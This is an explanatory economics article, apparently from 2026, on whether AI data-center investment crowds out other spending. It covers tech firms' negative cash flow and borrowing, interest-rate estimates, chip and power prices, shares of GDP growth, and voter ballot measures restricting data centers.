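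Alphabet raised far more than it needed to cover the gap. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock during the quarter. It will probably need the money, since its capital spending is likely to reach $300 billion in 2027, according to Gerut. If its cash from operations grew by 25 percent, as its revenue did over the past year, it would have about $210 billion to spend and would fall roughly $90 billion short.

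Meta has $82 billion in cash and securities, but it is creating a new class of shares that it could sell (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Meta said in a filing that it might need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years (EconoTimes, 2026, *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises*).

Borrowing increased before cash flow turned negative. The five largest cloud companies issued about $121 billion of bonds in 2025, according to Bank of America, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. Some borrowing, such as that by the Blue Owl venture behind Meta's Hyperion campus, doesn't appear on the technology companies' balance sheets. Blue Owl is a private credit company, whose funds lend directly instead of through banks or public bond markets.

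The combined shortfall at Alphabet and Meta was $11.2 billion, or about 0.14 percent of GDP at an annual rate. That figure greatly understates how much saving AI absorbs, because AI investment uses up national saving even when a company borrows nothing. If Alphabet had paid its cash to shareholders instead, they could have spent it or invested it elsewhere. The shift to outside money matters more for who controls the spending, because investors can now slow the boom by refusing to fund it. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 11 percent after its October report, and Meta's fell by 7 percent.

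### Estimated effects on interest rates

Economists usually discuss the long-run effect of AI in terms of the neutral interest rate, which Brookings describes as the inflation-adjusted rate at which household savings match the demand for funds from businesses and government. Nobody can observe this rate directly, and experts disagree on whether AI raises it.

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, thinks AI raises the neutral interest rate, because it increases demand for capital and because households that expect higher wages may save less. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Barr had modestly raised his estimate of the neutral rate because of higher productivity. They note that his colleague Stephen Miran takes a very different view. The Institute of International Finance and the British bank Barclays agree with Barr, according to Reuters.

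Kevin Warsh, President Trump's choice to lead the Federal Reserve, expects AI to raise productivity so much that the economy can grow quickly without inflation. Axios' *How AI complicates things for the Fed* (2026) explains that such growth would tend to justify lower interest rates. The investment company PIMCO also finds little empirical support for the idea that AI will raise the neutral rate. Companies have to build data centers before they can benefit from any productivity gains, so these views partly concern different periods. The Minneapolis Fed concludes that AI is moderately heating up the economy and that the productivity gains are still to come.

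Studies of government debt allow a rough estimate of how much a larger AI boom would raise interest rates. Research at the Congressional Budget Office found that each percentage point of GDP added to federal debt raises rates by 0.02 to 0.03 points. If AI companies borrowed an extra 3 percent of GDP a year for five years, and their debt had the same effect, rates would rise by 0.3 to 0.45 points. If mortgage rates rose from 6.0 to 6.4 percent, the monthly payment on a new 30-year, $400,000 mortgage would increase from about $2,398 to $2,502. That would discourage some home buyers but not stop housing construction.

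### Chips, power and construction workers

Prices of inputs, especially memory chips, are stronger evidence of crowding out than interest rates. AI servers need high-bandwidth memory, which Soto and colleagues describe as a binding constraint on larger models. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory, and dominate the high-bandwidth kind. Factory capacity they use for AI is unavailable for phones and laptops. The research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by more than 50 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The American memory maker Micron decided in December 2025 to stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so that it could supply larger customers.

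Computers and semiconductors make up about 16 percent of American goods imports, and their prices are now rising after decades of decline, according to Fiori and colleagues.

The effect on electricity prices depends on spare capacity. New customers share a grid's fixed costs, but if the grid is short of capacity, they also bid up the price for everyone. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price it pays rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–2025 to $270 for 2025–2026 and $329 for 2026–2027. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion, nearly two thirds of the 2025–2026 cost, to data centers. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states with faster growth in electricity demand from 2019 to 2024 tended to have smaller increases in retail prices.

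Gas turbines and transformers have also become expensive. The head of NextEra Energy, a large American power company, said in 2025 that a new gas plant cost about $2,400 per kilowatt, compared with $785 in 2022. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated the same year that the supply of large power transformers would fall 30 percent short of American demand, and that their prices had risen 77 percent since 2019. AI is only one cause. Utilities also need this equipment to replace old parts of the grid, and transformer prices began rising before the AI boom.

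Lichtenberg reports a Goldman Sachs estimate from December 2026 that employment in the kinds of construction used for data centers was 319,000 jobs higher than the industry's general trend since 2022 would predict. That difference, up from 212,000 in the bank's June report, equals about 4 percent of all American construction jobs. It is not a count of people working on data centers, and it doesn't show how many of them would otherwise have built something else.

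### What has given way so far

AI investment in the United States has already risen by more than two thirds as much as in the example. According to Goldman Sachs, annual AI hardware investment in the national accounts is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1 percent of GDP. This is higher than the middle estimate of 1.3 percent used earlier, probably because it counts all buyers, not just the four largest companies.

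The United States imported much of the equipment. AI-related products rose from 15 percent of American imports in 2023 to 23 percent in 2025, according to research cited by Axios. Fortune reports that these imports added about $200 billion to the trade deficit, or 0.6 percent of GDP.

Households have not cut their spending to offset AI investment. Rising share prices, partly based on hopes for AI, have made many of them richer and more willing to spend. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that if household wealth stopped growing in real terms in 2026, consumption growth would be about one percentage point lower. The AI boom may therefore be raising consumption, leaving fewer resources for other investment.

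Investment outside AI has been weak. In the first three quarters of 2025, spending on computers grew at annual rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent, while investment in housing and business structures fell, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a study by three Bank of Italy economists. In the fourth quarter, investment in computers and communications equipment rose by 61 percent, while investment in other equipment fell by 17 percent, an economist at Pantheon Macroeconomics told Fortune (2026). The pattern continued in 2026, when essentially all net job growth in construction and manufacturing came from four industries tied to data centers, utilities and related infrastructure, according to Sen (2026) in *The AI Buildout Is Now What's Powering the Job Market*.

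This pattern is consistent with crowding out, but it has other possible causes. The Cato Institute shows that AI equipment enters the country almost free of tariffs, while tariffs on other goods rose sharply in 2025, so a company buying farm machinery faced a cost that a company buying servers largely avoided. Housing was already weak in 2023 because the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates to fight inflation before AI spending became large. AI has taken a larger share of investment, but nobody has shown how much more investment other sectors would have received without it.

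### How much AI adds to growth

Estimates of AI's contribution to U.S. economic growth vary widely, mainly because some count imported equipment and others subtract it. Gizmodo reports that the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025, while Goldman Sachs put AI's contribution for the year at "basically zero."

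| Estimate | Period | Share of growth, imports included | Share of growth, imports subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | 92% | – |
| Evercore ISI, an investment bank | First half of 2025 | 70% | about 20% |
| Bank of Italy economists | First three quarters of 2025 | – | about 20% |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | – | about 0% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 56% | 35% |
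| Knightley, an economist at the bank ING | Year to the second quarter of 2026 | 50% | – |

Furman's 92 percent figure is also high because growth was low. GDP grew at an average annual rate of only 1.6 percent in that half-year, so a contribution of about 1.5 points made up nearly all of the growth.

Estimates that subtract imports are the right ones for American production, but they also have errors. The Bank of Italy economists count all software and information processing equipment, some of which companies would have bought without AI. Subtracting every imported computer would make the estimate too low, because households buy some of them. Soto and colleagues therefore subtract only a share of computer imports, equal to capital goods' share of the country's total imports of capital and consumer goods. If the United States imported $60 billion of capital goods and $40 billion of consumer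 goods, they would subtract 60 percent of computer imports.

AI investment probably accounted for no more than about a fifth of American growth in 2025, and for about a third in early 2026. Consumer spending contributed more in 2025, adding 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 percentage points to growth in the first three quarters, compared with 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points from technology investment after subtracting imports.

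Estimates that include imports are useful for studying crowding out in financial markets, because companies have to pay for imported servers too. The smaller estimates, which exclude imports, are a better guide to how much American labor and factory capacity AI investment uses.

### The case that AI displaces little

Past technology booms suggest that AI investment might displace little other spending. Fiori and colleagues used American data from 1993 to 2019 to estimate the effects of technological improvements that companies can use only by buying new equipment. After a typical improvement, investment rose by about 2 percent in the first year, or about 0.4 percent of GDP. Output gradually rose by about 0.5 percent, and the country's external deficit widened by 0.2 percent of GDP. Once output had risen, the extra output and foreign money together exceeded the extra investment, so consumption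 could grow.

But an increase of 3 percent of GDP would be more than seven times as large, and the effects might not grow in proportion. The earlier gains also came partly from falling equipment prices, whereas import prices for computers and chips have been rising. Fiori and colleagues warn that the external deficit could last longer this time.

AI data centers also add to GDP after they open, by selling computing services. The Bank of Italy economists calculate that a fully used data center earns back its cost in about a year, so its yearly sales should soon be about as large as the investment. They assume that a rack costing $4.5 million, including its share of the building, rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. That looks too optimistic, because it would mean annual revenue of $44 billion to $67 billion for a one-gigawatt site, while OpenAI earns about $10.5 billion per gigawatt.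 At OpenAI's figure, a $38 billion site with yearly running costs of $0.9 billion would take four years to earn back its cost, before interest and research costs.

Foreign capital is the strongest part of the case, because it lets the United States build now and save later. But foreign investors expect a return. If they lent the 1.8 percent of GDP that imports cost in the first example, about $600 billion, at 4 percent interest, each year of the boom would add $24 billion to the annual interest Americans owe them.

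### Limits set by voters

On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centers and opposed development in 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 27 restrictive measures that voters approved and 13 measures favorable to development that they rejected. The approved measures included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review certain developments, including data centers.

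Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that voters worried about data centers' electricity and water use, noise and land use. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also mentions energy bills and local control. People can see these forms of displacement where they live, unlike a slightly higher interest rate.

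The 41 measures reached the ballot in places where the issue was already contested, so they are not a random sample. Nine were nonbinding, and 21 were in Ohio. But opposition extends beyond those places, at least in Ohio, where 71 percent of people in an October poll favored a temporary ban on new data centers. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) cites two Brookings researchers who think the results may lead to further policy changes.

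Local bans mostly move data centers elsewhere, so they raise costs and cause delays more than they limit national spending. Statewide bans would be more serious, particularly in states with good grid connections. Some local limits apply even to small AI sites. Several Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, a fortieth of a one-gigawatt campus. In Janesville, Wisconsin, developers of one former industrial site now need voters' approval for any project costing more than $450 million. That amount would pay for only about 12 megawatts of AI capacity, including the chips.
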